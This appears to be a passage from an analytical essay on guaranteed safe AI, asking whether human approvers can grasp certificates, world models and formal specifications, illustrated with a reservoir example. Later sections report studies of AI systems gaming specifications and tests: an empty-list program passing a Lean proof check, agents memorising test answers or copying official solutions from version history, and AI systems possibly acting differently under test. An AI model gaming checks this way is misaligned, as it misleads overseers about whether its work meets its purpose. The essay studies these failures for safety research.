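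Believing a plan is safe because it has a certificate is therefore best described as justified trust. If everything in the trust base is right and the approver has good reason to think so, it seems fair to call it knowledge as well. It is better than taking the planner's word, because the approver doesn't have to trust the planner. Appel made a similar case for the four-colour proof, saying that readers who were still worried could write their own program and rerun the check. Approvers who doubt a verifier can likewise have someone write a second one.

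An approver who has studied the reservoir model still knows how storms, normal days and releases would affect the water level, so if the model is accurate, they understand the reservoir. They haven't read the plan, but they can use their understanding of the reservoir to learn about it.

### Questioning the plan through the model

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to answer queries about what would happen if the AI produced a given output. A person can therefore run a plan in the model without reading it and look at the predicted results. davidad's stakeholders would have received reports of roughly this kind, and ARIA's 2024 design included sample trajectories. An approver who can ask the model their own questions might learn considerably more than from the reports or sample trajectories.

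Suppose the approver first runs the reservoir plan through the model to predict the water level at the end of the week. With the 1 m schedule, the chance that the level will be 6 m or 7 m is between 72% and 96%. This is a range because the model allows a range of storm probabilities. Models with more uncertainty give vaguer answers. If a model lists what other people might do without assigning probabilities, the approver learns which results are possible but not which to expect.

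They could then ask a counterfactual question, such as what would happen if the week began at 7 m. Four storms would then be enough to cause an overflow, and at the highest storm probability the chance of exactly four is 35 × 0.15⁴ × 0.85³ ≈ 0.0109. Adding 0.0012 for five or more gives an overflow probability of about 1.2%, so the plan would fail. The probability is the same if the week begins at 6 m but the gates jam shut for any one day. The approver has learned that the plan has less than a metre to spare, which they would not have guessed from the certificate.

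An approver who can choose which trajectories to see learns even more. If they ask for a week without storms, the water stays at 6 m every day. Each normal day adds 1 m, so the plan must release 1 m a day, and the approver has learned the entire schedule from one trajectory. If they ask for a week that overflows, it will contain at least five storms, because any week with four or fewer stays within the limit. The approver can now fully explain why the plan works.

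This is easy only because the schedule is fixed. If a neural network chose each release based on the weather so far, the approver might have to look at all 128 possible sequences of normal and stormy days to know how it would behave in a week. For 30 days, there are more than a billion sequences. Random samples would mostly show ordinary weeks. Even with the 1 m schedule and the highest storm probability, 100 random weeks have only about a 12% chance of including an overflow. The approver has to think of the unusual situations that matter and ask about them. For large models, the approver also has to trust the simulator, because nobody can redo its calculations by hand.

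They can't use the model to learn about anything it leaves out. The reservoir model does not include the town downstream, so querying it won't reveal that a plan would flood the town.

Queries help least with finding out why the planner chose this plan. Grimm (2005) describes understanding as grasping, not just being told, what the difference between alternatives depends on. The approver can invent other plans, run them, and see that releasing 1.5 m a day would leave 3.5 m less water at the end of the week. This shows the consequences of the choice but not why the planner made it. The planner may have chosen this plan to save water for irrigation, or it may have submitted the first plan that passed.

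For the reservoir, the comparison comes out as follows.

| | Reading the schedule and the model | Certificate, model and specification only | After questioning the plan through the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 m a day for seven days | Unknown | All seven, from one week without storms |
| Why they work | Releases cancel the normal rise, so an overflow takes five storms | Unknown | The same explanation, if the approver asks the right questions |
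| What will result | 6 m plus 1 m for every storm | At most a 1% chance of exceeding 10 m | A 72–96% chance of ending at 6 m or 7 m |
| Excluded harms | Overflow, after a calculation | Overflow, up to the 1% limit | Overflow, and how close the plan is to failing |
| Why this plan | Unknown unless the planner explains | Unknown | How its results compare with those of other plans, but not the planner's reason |

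A summary written by the planner would be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a specification could require a system to be truthful or to explain its actions. A verifier could in principle check any claims in the summary that people can express in the model's terms, but the planner would still decide what to include. Summaries also tend to make people feel that they understand, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by the psychologist Frank Keil on how unreliable this feeling is. People often think they know how a helicopter stays up or how pedals drive a bicycle, and are often badly wrong.

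Suppose the AI system had submitted the 1.5 m schedule with this summary: "The water will stay at least half a metre below the limit, even if there is a storm every day." This is true, and a verifier would confirm it, so it sounds like a good reason to approve the plan without asking anything else. But the approver would not learn that a week without storms leaves only 2.5 m of water in the reservoir, which they would have found out if they had asked about a dry week.

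## Can people read a formal specification correctly?

People often misread formal specifications, including short ones, and training only partly helps. In one set of surveys, students and researchers made mistakes in 15% to 24% of their translations of short formulas into English. In another experiment, people who had to judge whether a specification guaranteed a good result were right less than half the time, and they did no better when the specification was in English. Showing people examples of what a specification allows looks more promising, but the evidence is still limited.

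### A formula and its near neighbours

The reservoir's specification, at most a 1% chance that the water exceeds 10 m, is a single limit. Many specifications also have to state what must happen when, and engineers often write these in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a widely used version, treats time as a series of steps and has four main operators:

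- G(x): x is true now and at every later step.
- F(x): x is true now or at some later step.
- X(x): x is true at the next step.
- x U y: y is true now or at some later step, and x is true at every step until then.

Suppose each step is a day and people want the reservoir's gates to open after storms. They could write G(storm → F(open)), where the arrow means "if … then". This means that whenever there is a storm, the gates are open that day or on some later day. Changing or dropping one operator gives a very different requirement.

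| Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|
| G(storm → F(open)) | After every storm, the gates are open at some point, that day or later |
| G(storm → X(open)) | The gates are open on the day after every storm |
| G(storm → G(open)) | From the first storm onwards, the gates are open every day |
| storm → F(open) | If there is a storm on the first day, the gates are open at some point; later storms don't matter |
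| F(storm → F(open)) | Almost nothing, because a single day without a storm is enough |

The formula that starts with F is weak because, in logic, an if–then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. On a calm day, "if there is a storm, the gates open" is true whatever the gates do. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and it is easy to overlook.

### How often people misread short formulas

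Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how well people understand LTL. The project began when two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it, although some of the audience knew the logic.

The study consisted of four surveys over two years. The first, with 90 students on a university logic course, collected common mistakes. The other three tested two later groups of students and a group of researchers, most of whom worked on formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). The questions were about simple things, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

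| Group | Errors translating formulas into English | Errors translating English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, explaining their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Approvers mostly need to read formulas, which is easier than writing them. They also need to catch the specification writer's mistakes, and the most common one was leaving out the operator G ("always"). Without it, a rule meant for every storm covers only a storm on the first day.

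Much of the readers' trouble came from the operator U, "until". Suppose a specification for the reservoir includes the formula closed U alarm, which requires the gates to stay closed until the alarm sounds, and the alarm to sound eventually. About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 students who explained their reasoning made a mistake that would lead them to think this formula allows a week in which the alarm never sounds. Other people assumed that the first condition has to end when the second begins, probably because "the shop is open until six" suggests that it then closes. An approver who made this mistake would think the gates must open when the alarm sounds, and might approve a specification that lets them stay shut through a flood.

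People also overlooked vacuous truth. One formula meant that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. Several people translated this as "the red light blinks forever", but the formula is also true if the light never comes on.

### Judging whether a specification is good enough

One remedy is to give people the specification in English. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with signal temporal logic, which adds measurements and time limits to LTL. For example, G[0,7](level ≤ 10) means that the water stays at or below 10 m from day 0 to day 7. If someone writes F instead of G, the water only has to be at or below 10 m at some moment that week, so the reservoir could overflow for the rest of the week and still meet the specification.

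The 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers at MIT and from research groups in formal methods. After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each of them judged 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. They saw the starting positions and a specification for the blue team's plans, and chose one of three answers:

- every plan that meets the specification wins the game;
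- some plans that meet it lose;
- no plan can meet it.

The specification appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. No specification was longer than 49 symbols. Participants earned more money for each correct answer.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%. The specification was valid in half of the possible cases, so someone who always answered "every plan wins" would have scored about 50%. Participants preferred the English text, but neither it nor the decision tree significantly changed their scores. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle.

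Participants also tended to accept bad specifications. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. The researchers found a similar, weaker pattern when they reanalysed some of the LTL survey data, and earlier research on Z, another specification language, had reported the same bias. For an approver, accepting a bad specification is worse than rejecting a good one, because it lets harmful plans through rather than just wasting time.

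Experience with formal methods helped only a little, with a correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score. The 13 participants who knew the subject best were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, so an organisation couldn't use their confidence to decide which judgements to check again. The earlier research on Z also found that people trained in the language fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula referred to real things, as many formulas in a specification about dams and towns would.

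The 45% figure measures more than reading, because a person could understand every symbol and still fail to think of a losing plan. The LTL surveys come closer to measuring reading alone, and people did much better in them. Siu and colleagues caution against applying their figures directly to real systems, where people would have more experience of the task and more at stake. Their experiment didn't include a group that reviewed the plans themselves, so it can't show whether plan review would have gone better. It does undermine the common assumption that people can interpret specifications in temporal logic. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this, and none had tested it on anyone but their own authors.

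A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried active learning, in which people work through problems themselves instead of only reading. Participants still found it tricky to validate systems using formal logic.

### Machine-checked theorems that state the wrong thing

Some mathematicians already work much as approvers would under guaranteed safe AI. They read the formal statement of a theorem and let a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, check every step of the proof. When AI systems began to write the proofs as well, reading the statement became the main job left for people.

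In late November 2025, an AI system called Aristotle, made by the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of problem 124 in a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem had been open for about 30 years. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Kevin Buzzard wrote that they first needed someone who knew the problem to confirm that the statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, replied that the proof was correct, and that the formal statement was also correct in the sense that it matched a question Erdős had asked in 1997. But Erdős had also asked a harder version in a 1996 paper, which the AI's proof did not appear to address. The easier version turned out to be about as hard as a mathematics competition problem.

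Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version and had written it down wrongly in 1997. If so, a reader who compared the Lean statement with Erdős's words would not have found the mistake, because it was already in the words. Safety specifications can go wrong in the same way if people misstate what they want and an AI system translates their words perfectly.

Translation into formal language can introduce errors. The mathematician John Baez reports that for another Erdős problem, number 480, Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal statement. A single English word can also have several formal meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give the example of "density", which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets this share never settles on one value as you count higher, so mathematicians also use an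 upper density and a lower density, the highest and lowest values it keeps approaching. The answer to one part of problem 741 depends on which density is meant. An AI system disproved that part for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the question is still open for lower density.

Readers have to check definitions as well as the statement that uses them. A whole number is "powerful" if, whenever a prime divides it, the square of that prime does too. *FrontierMath Erdős* includes the conjecture that no three consecutive numbers are powerful. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) points out that 0 and 1 also count as powerful under the standard Lean definition. Lean's list of prime factors is empty for both, so the condition is vacuously true. This doesn't affect the conjecture, since any three consecutive numbers that include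 0 or 1 also include 2, which isn't powerful. But someone had to notice that 0 and 1 count and check that this was harmless, and the issue isn't obvious from the definition.

An AI system translated 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences into Lean, and another resolved 44 of them. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), a person reviewed all 44 and found no misstatements. This is encouraging, especially because misstated conjectures are probably easier to resolve and so more likely to be among the 44. But if we treat the 44 as a random sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%. Nobody reviewed the other 448 for *OEIS Open*, which says at least some of the conjectures are probably misstated.

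A program can at least ensure that the statement doesn't change after people have approved it. The checker in *FrontierMath Erdős* accepts a proof only if the theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to the approved versions. For the reservoir, such a check would stop the planner from redefining "overflow" after approval. It wouldn't help if the approvers had misunderstood "overflow" themselves. AI translated 18 conjectures into Lean for *FrontierMath Erdős*, and Bloom read each Lean statement himself. He is one of the world's leading experts on these problems, and few safety specifications will have a reader who knows their subject so well.

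### Testing a specification on examples

A mathematician can at least compare a formal statement with a published problem, but most specifications can be compared only with what people have in mind. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person might expect 1, 2, 3, 4 and another might expect 1, 3, 4, because 2 appeared twice. Both readings are reasonable, and only the person who made the request knows which is right.

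Lahiri suggests testing specifications on examples, much as programmers test code. A specification should accept the right result, which he calls soundness, and reject wrong results, which he calls completeness. A program measures completeness by changing a correct result in various ways and counting how many of the changed versions the specification rejects.

This can catch errors that experts miss. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong". Suppose the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, so that the correct result is 2, 3. The specification handles four wrong results as follows:

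- 2, 3, 4: rejected, because 4 isn't in the first list.
- 2, 2, 3: rejected, because 2 appears twice.
- 2 alone: accepted.
- An empty list: accepted.

It catches only two of the four. A program that always returned an empty list would meet this specification for any input, because a rule about every element of the result is vacuously true when there are no elements. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixes this by requiring every element the lists have in common to appear in the result. In Lahiri's notation, this changes one arrow. Across the whole evaluation, the automated tests found three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two with copy-and-paste errors that reviewers had missed.

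These tests still need someone to supply the correct results. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, asks the user for them. It has an AI model write several candidate programs for a request, looks for inputs on which the candidates disagree, and shows the user a possible result for one of these inputs. The user answers yes, no or undefined, and the system discards the programs that don't fit. For the common-elements task, it might ask whether the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. Someone who answers no has shown that they don't want duplicates, without having to read a formula or come up with the question.

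In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84% and made the work feel less mentally demanding. The effect is large, but the study was small, and the developers were judging short benchmark programs, not specifications for a power grid. Still, the result suggests that people may be much better at judging concrete cases than general rules.

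### Three reasons for hope

Much of this had already come up in the discussion below davidad's 2022 post on the Open Agency Architecture. One commenter objected that people evaluate formal statements badly, "even when they're only a few hundred lines long", and asked why people shouldn't judge plans directly, since they have to use informal judgement to decide whether a specification is good. davidad replied that people's informal judgement of outcomes is inconsistent, and their judgement of plans even more so. He compared formal specifications to laws, which over the centuries have made it clearer which acts count as bad and, in his view, greatly reduced them. He also gave three reasons why people could learn to understand formal specifications well enough.

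His first reason is that the best specifications might be surprisingly short. This relies on natural abstractions, concepts that summarise the world so well that very different minds would arrive at them independently. If "harm" is such a concept, a few lines might be enough to define it. A shorter specification would have fewer places where an error could go unnoticed, but people misread the specifications in the experiments above even though those were short. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of length or complexity, although they tested a narrow range. GPT-4's faulty specification was only two lines long. A very compact specification may even be harder to check in one respect, because each word carries more meaning.

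davidad's second reason is code review, as practised at Google, whose code he calls highly reliable. Several reviewers help a great deal if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each of three students misreads a formula 23% of the time, as in the first group in the table of LTL errors. If their mistakes are independent, all three will misread the same formula only about 1% of the time (0.23³ ≈ 0.012). But about half of that group had the same misconception about "until". If three of them review a formula whose safety depends on that operator, the chance that all three misread it in the same way is about one in eight. Google also runs its code, so tests and complaints from users can reveal what its reviewers missed. An approver has to get the specification right before anyone has seen the results.

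The third reason is AI assistance. davidad warned that reading a language model's output can't replace understanding the formal text, because that output is often untrue. The experiments support his warning, since even accurate English versions of the formulas didn't help people judge them. Help seems to work better when it gives people cases to judge instead of explanations. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that shows examples of the behaviour a formula allows. The tool helped even the researchers, who know logic well, find gaps between what they had written and what they meant. *ClarifySTL* (2026) presents an AI agent that asks people to clarify their requirements before it translates them into signal temporal logic. The auditing tools that ARIA wants to develop would also look for revealing cases.

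People can rely on such an example without trusting the AI system that chose it, because a simple program can check whether the formula accepts it. If an approver thinks that closed U alarm forces the gates to open, a tool could show them that the formula allows a week in which the alarm sounds on Tuesday and the gates stay shut until Sunday. The approver would probably see the problem at once, without knowing any temporal logic.

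The hard part is finding that week. Lahiri lists this as an open problem because TiCoder has to generate many candidate programs to find the points on which they differ, which takes a lot of computation for larger tasks. He also notes that specifications with complicated logical structure are hard to test on examples with current tools. One could adapt TiCoder's approach by having several AI systems translate the same request into temporal logic and showing people the weeks on which the translations differ. But if all the systems mistranslated "until" in the same way, their translations would match and the approver would never see the week with the closed gates.

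## Can people approve a specification without foreseeing the plans that satisfy it?

Approving a specification means approving every plan that satisfies it, including plans nobody has thought of. This can be reasonable if the specification limits something that any harmful plan would have to affect, because the limit then covers unforeseen plans too. It is much riskier if plans that meet the specification are only usually safe, because a capable planner may find one that isn't. People and AI systems can search for bad plans that a specification allows, but finding none is only weak evidence that the plan an optimiser chooses will be safe.

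Suppose the approver perfectly understands the reservoir's 1% limit on overflow, and the week begins with the water at 6 m. An AI system submits a plan that releases 1 m of water a day, all between six and seven in the evening. The world model uses only the daily total, so the verifier calculates the same 0.12% chance of overflow as before and passes the plan. But the model leaves out a campsite on the riverbank below the dam, and the release floods it every evening.

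The approver didn't misread anything but never pictured this plan. They have also approved a plan they probably didn't picture, which releases 2 m a day and would empty the reservoir after six days without a storm.

### A specification only has to be sufficient

The main defence of endorsement is that a safety specification doesn't have to describe everything people value. davidad wanted a formal property that limits some of the worst outcomes and secures a minimum of good ones. Such a property can ensure that every plan that meets it is safe, even though some safe plans fail it. Dalrymple and colleagues call such safety conditions "conservative".

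Dalrymple's example of an 80-decibel limit for concerts shows why people might be able to approve a specification without foreseeing the plans that satisfy it. The limit covers even music that nobody has written yet, because music can damage hearing only through sound. The person who sets the limit needs to understand how sound affects hearing, but doesn't need to predict what composers will write.

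A similar rule for the reservoir might limit the river's rise below the dam to 10 cm an hour. This would protect campers, anglers and cattle without mentioning any of them, and it would rule out the evening release. It would also rule out some harmless plans, such as a fast release on a winter night when nobody is near the river.

davidad's comparison with laws supports the same point. A law against murder covers methods of killing that nobody had invented when legislators passed it, because it names the result instead of listing the methods. People can reasonably support this law without imagining every act it forbids or permits.

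The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis extends this reasoning to existential catastrophes, replacing the sound level with a set of features that people can understand. Dalrymple was optimistic about it largely because of Critch and Garrabrant's work on boundaries. A boundary is roughly whatever separates a person, a group or another living system from its surroundings. A specification could forbid an AI system from breaking through people's boundaries. A surge of water that drowns a camper breaks through the camper's boundary, so the rule would exclude the evening release without mentioning campsites, provided that the world model included the campers. Dalrymple expected such rules to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside a person's boundary.

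davidad presented all this as a stopgap. He accepted that people would eventually need a more ambitious way to teach AI systems what they value, and thought that getting through the current period of danger would not require very much of it.

The concert is a favourable case, though, because people understand how loud sound damages hearing, and the limit applies to the only thing that can cause this kind of damage. The limit doesn't protect the audience from a fire or a crush at the exits. An AI system could cause a global catastrophe in many ways, some of which nobody has described, and davidad's post does not list the features that would cover them all. The hypothesis seems most plausible for harms whose causes people already understand well.

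### Limits, scores and Goodhart's law

Guaranteed safe AI also tries to give planners less reason to exploit a specification. Suppose people scored each plan by how far the water stayed below 10 m. A planner could keep raising its score by releasing more water until the reservoir was empty. With a limit of 1%, the planner gains nothing more from the specification once its plan meets the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely.

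This removes only the pressure that comes from the specification itself. A useful planner also has a task, and in a 2024 thesis Dalrymple asked for AI controllers that are safe and perform better than existing ones. Suppose the dam's electricity sells for £200 per unit between six and seven in the evening and £50 at other times. If the turbines can handle the flow, releasing all the water in that hour earns £200 per unit, while spreading it evenly over the day earns an average of about £56. A planner that maximises revenue within the safety limit will choose the evening release, even though it gains nothing by making an overflow less likely.

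A reader of davidad's post warned that anything able to find a suitable policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". A planner can create this pressure without any intent to harm, just by searching hard for plans that do well at the task. Some of the best plans may do well because they use something the specification left out.

Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 observation by the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the general problem. Dalrymple and colleagues give the common version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose that for thirty years the reservoir's operators have spread their releases over the day, and their records show that nobody downstream came to harm in weeks when the water was below 10 m. The water level looks like a good measure of safety, but part of the safety came from spreading the releases. A planner that doesn't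 spread them can keep the level low and still flood the campsite.

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable when a strong planner optimises against it. But if a specification is sufficient for safety, every plan that meets it is safe, including the one an optimiser picks, so Goodhart's law can't undermine it. The disagreement over the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is therefore largely about whether people can tell a condition that guarantees safety from one that has only coincided with it so far. Past experience can't settle this, because the two conditions look the same until someone tries an unusual plan.

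### Cases nobody foresaw

Lawyers have long had to apply rules to situations that the rules' writers did not foresee. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed this in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty "open texture".

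Legislators can't foresee every situation, and Hart thought that their aims are also unsettled until the situation comes up. Before a child arrives with an electric toy car, nobody has decided how much of the park's quiet to give up for children's enjoyment. Someone, often a judge, then has to choose. Hart warned against trying to avoid this choice by fixing a rule's meaning completely in advance, because that decides future cases blindly.

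A formal specification does fix its meaning in advance. Every plan passes or fails, and the verifier treats the evening release like any other plan with the same daily total. This is a weakness in davidad's comparison with laws, because judges can consider what a law was for. A defender could reply that a conservative specification forbids doubtful cases, but this helps only if people know what to be conservative about. For example, they can set a cautious limit on how fast the river rises only if they have considered how releases affect the river.

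Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield made a similar argument from economics in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists regard most contracts as incomplete because people can't foresee everything, writing out every case is expensive, and courts can't check some things that matter. Contracts still work fairly well because laws and social norms fill many of the gaps.

One of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples is a robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot has no reason to go around it. A human worker with a contract to move boxes would go around the vase without being told, because they know the employer would object to breaking it and that they might have to pay. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to draw on the norms that fill gaps in human contracts.

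A human dam operator whose instructions covered only the water level would still think about people downstream. The proposal for guaranteed safe AI is meant to work even with a planner that doesn't fill such gaps, so the people who write the specification have to include those concerns.

People could try to write the missing judgement into the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues mention defining harm partly by how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. This would bring back something like Hart's judge, but the verifier would need a model of how those people judge, probably a neural network. A planner could then search for outcomes that this model wrongly accepts.

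### When AI systems meet the letter of a task

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that AI systems do find results that satisfy a specification and defeat its purpose. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a clear example. An AI model had to write a program and prove in Lean that it met a specification, which was supposed to require the program to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification set two conditions:

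- The result is in order.
- A number is in the result if and only if it is in the original list and appears exactly once in the result.

The model wrote a program that returns an empty list for every input, and the proof checker accepted it. An empty list is sorted. No number is in it, and no number appears in it exactly once. Both sides of the "if and only if" are therefore false for every number, which makes the condition true.

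Other wrong answers pass besides the empty list. Any selection of the original numbers meets the specification if it is in order and has no duplicates. If the original list contains six different numbers, 2⁶ = 64 results pass, and only one of them is right. The person who wrote the specification presumably had that one in mind and never considered the other 63.

In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple argued that a proof checker's feedback is much harder to "reward hack" than a set of tests, because the AI system has to prove that its program is correct in every case. This is true of a program that memorises the answers to the tests, which will fail on other inputs and so can't be proved correct for all of them. But the empty list meets the faulty specification for every input, and a proof can't reveal that people wanted something else.

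Similar gaps exist in the specifications of verified software. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that a tool called IronSpec found ten specification mistakes in six systems verified with the programming language Dafny. Each mistake let an incorrect program pass. In earlier work on verified distributed systems, researchers made a small change that stopped the software from removing duplicate requests, and the software still met its specification.

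AI-written specifications often have the same fault. *Re:Form* (2025) analyses 115 failures by an AI model that writes Dafny specifications and programs. The specification was weaker than the correct one in 60 of them and trivial in only 4. Weak specifications are probably more dangerous for approvers than trivial ones, because a single missing condition is harder to notice than a specification that requires almost nothing.

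There is more evidence about tests than about formal specifications. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with written requirements and visible tests. It then ran hidden tests that combined features the visible tests had checked separately. For a database program, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows, and a hidden test might use both in one query. The written requirements covered these combinations, so a program that met the requirements would pass both the visible and hidden tests.

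All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points for projects whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points for projects above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests.

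Searching for longer didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. Codex had its largest gap when the search always kept the program with the best visible score, although another agent did better with this method than with a more elaborate search. The gaps can come from deliberate cheating or from an agent failing to make its features work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that unfinished work explains part of them. The cause makes little difference to an approver, because in both cases the plan meets the specification but misses its purpose.

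In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate deliberate exploitation from honest failure. They examined 3,810 attempts that had passed the tests and counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited a flaw or misrepresented its work to pass. In many violations, the agent found the official solution in the project's version history. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, the share of passed tasks with at least one violation changed as follows.

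| Developer | Earlier model | Model with the highest rate | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

These comparisons are rough because the models didn't all work under the same conditions. The fall at the end does hold for Anthropic's models, at least on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, where the rate was 67% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. Rates were much lower on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, ranging from about 1% to 13% in the comparisons that Luo and colleagues highlight.

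More capable models therefore don't always exploit their tests more. This is good news, but it gives limited support to guaranteed safe AI. If the latest models leave flaws alone because their developers trained them to behave better, safety still depends partly on the planner's good behaviour, and approving a specification was meant to avoid that dependence.

### Searching for plans people would reject

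An obvious remedy is to look for bad plans that satisfy a specification before approving it, as davidad's elicitors were meant to do. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest asking AI systems for cases on which two candidate specifications disagree, so people can see what choosing one over the other would mean.

For the reservoir, an AI system might first show the approver the plan that releases 2 m a day. The approver would see that this plan empties the reservoir and would add a minimum water level to the specification. This works well because the model already tracks the water level and people only forgot to set a lower limit.

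The evening release is harder to find. In the model, the water starts at 6 m and rises a little after storms, as it does when the gates release the same amount evenly. An approver who looked at a hundred of these weeks would see nothing wrong. The AI system would have to look beyond the model, notice that the plan opens the gates for only one hour, and check what a sudden release does to a river. Today's AI systems could probably do this for a dam, because people have written a lot about dams. It is less clear that they could do it for a plan that works in a way nobody has written about.

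Some evidence suggests that automated search works on software. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), tests exposed all the specification defects in a set of 110 Dafny programs, even where the program had passed verification. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier system in which one AI agent looks for ways to cheat on a task, another repairs the task, and a third confirms that legitimate solutions still pass. On one benchmark, the system reduced the success rate of cheating from 62% to 0%.

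The DafnyCert method produces certificates that a specification is weak or strong. People can check both kinds with ordinary Dafny tools, without trusting the system that produced them.

After finding a bad plan, people still have to repair the specification in a way that blocks other routes to the same result. Luo and colleagues found that blocking one route to a hidden solution could leave another open. They repaired the task, let agents try it again and checked the new attempts. No attempt against the final repairs reached the hidden solution, though they tested this in only three case studies. For the reservoir, a ban on one-hour releases would still allow a two-hour release, but the limit on how fast the river rises would apply to both.

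People learn less about a specification from a search that finds no bad plans than from one that finds some. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis makes the same point about testing AI systems, where finding a problem proves that it exists but finding none gives very little confidence that the system is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They use this to argue for formal guarantees instead of testing. But if people approve a specification because a search found no bad plans, the guarantee still depends on testing.

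The value of a search also depends on which cases it tries. Lahiri similarly says that when specifications are tested with deliberately wrong results, those results should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems actually make. Under Dalrymple's 2024 plan, the AI systems that help people write specifications could be much weaker than the final controller, which might then find plans that the weaker systems missed. Using a system as strong as the controller to search for bad plans would reduce this problem, but that system might not report everything it found.

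### What 300 acceptable plans can show

People could review a random sample of plans instead of searching for the worst ones. ARIA wanted AI assistants to help people review sample trajectories, either as a spot check or as part of more thorough red-teaming. An advantage of random sampling is that people can calculate what the sample shows.

Suppose a computer draws 300 plans at random from all those that satisfy the specification, and people find nothing objectionable in any of them. Let q be the share of compliant plans that people would object to. If the draws are independent, the chance of seeing no objectionable plan is:

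P(no objections in 300 plans) = (1 − q)³⁰⁰

If 1% of compliant plans are objectionable, the chance that 300 randomly drawn plans include none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or just under 5%. The chance is smaller if the share is larger. If people review 300 such plans and object to none, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of compliant plans are objectionable. Dividing 3 by the number of plans reviewed gives approximately the same limit, here 3/300, or 1%.

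This assumes that reviewers recognise every objectionable plan they see. If they notice only half of them, the same result supports a limit of about 2%. The calculation also depends on how the plans are drawn, because there are many ways to sample at random from an enormous set, and each gives "1% of plans" a different meaning.

Even if all of this goes well, the approvers learn very little about the plan that the AI system will submit. Suppose 1,000 of the million compliant plans for the reservoir flood the campsite. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%, so the approvers will probably see nothing wrong. But the planner doesn't choose at random. If the plans that flood the campsite also earn the most from electricity, a planner that maximises revenue will always choose one of them.

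A larger sample would not solve this. To show with 95% confidence that at most one plan in a million is objectionable, people would have to review about three million plans. A strong planner could still find an objectionable plan, however rare, and would do so reliably if that plan scored higher than every other plan.

Sampling the planner's own choices would be more useful. People could give it 300 combinations of starting level, weather forecast and electricity price, and look at the plan it selects for each. If they find nothing objectionable, the same calculation shows that the planner would choose an objectionable plan in at most about 1% of situations like these. People would still be reviewing plans, but only 300 of them. The result is weak evidence about a more capable planner or a new kind of situation, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI system might recognise a test and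 behave differently during it.

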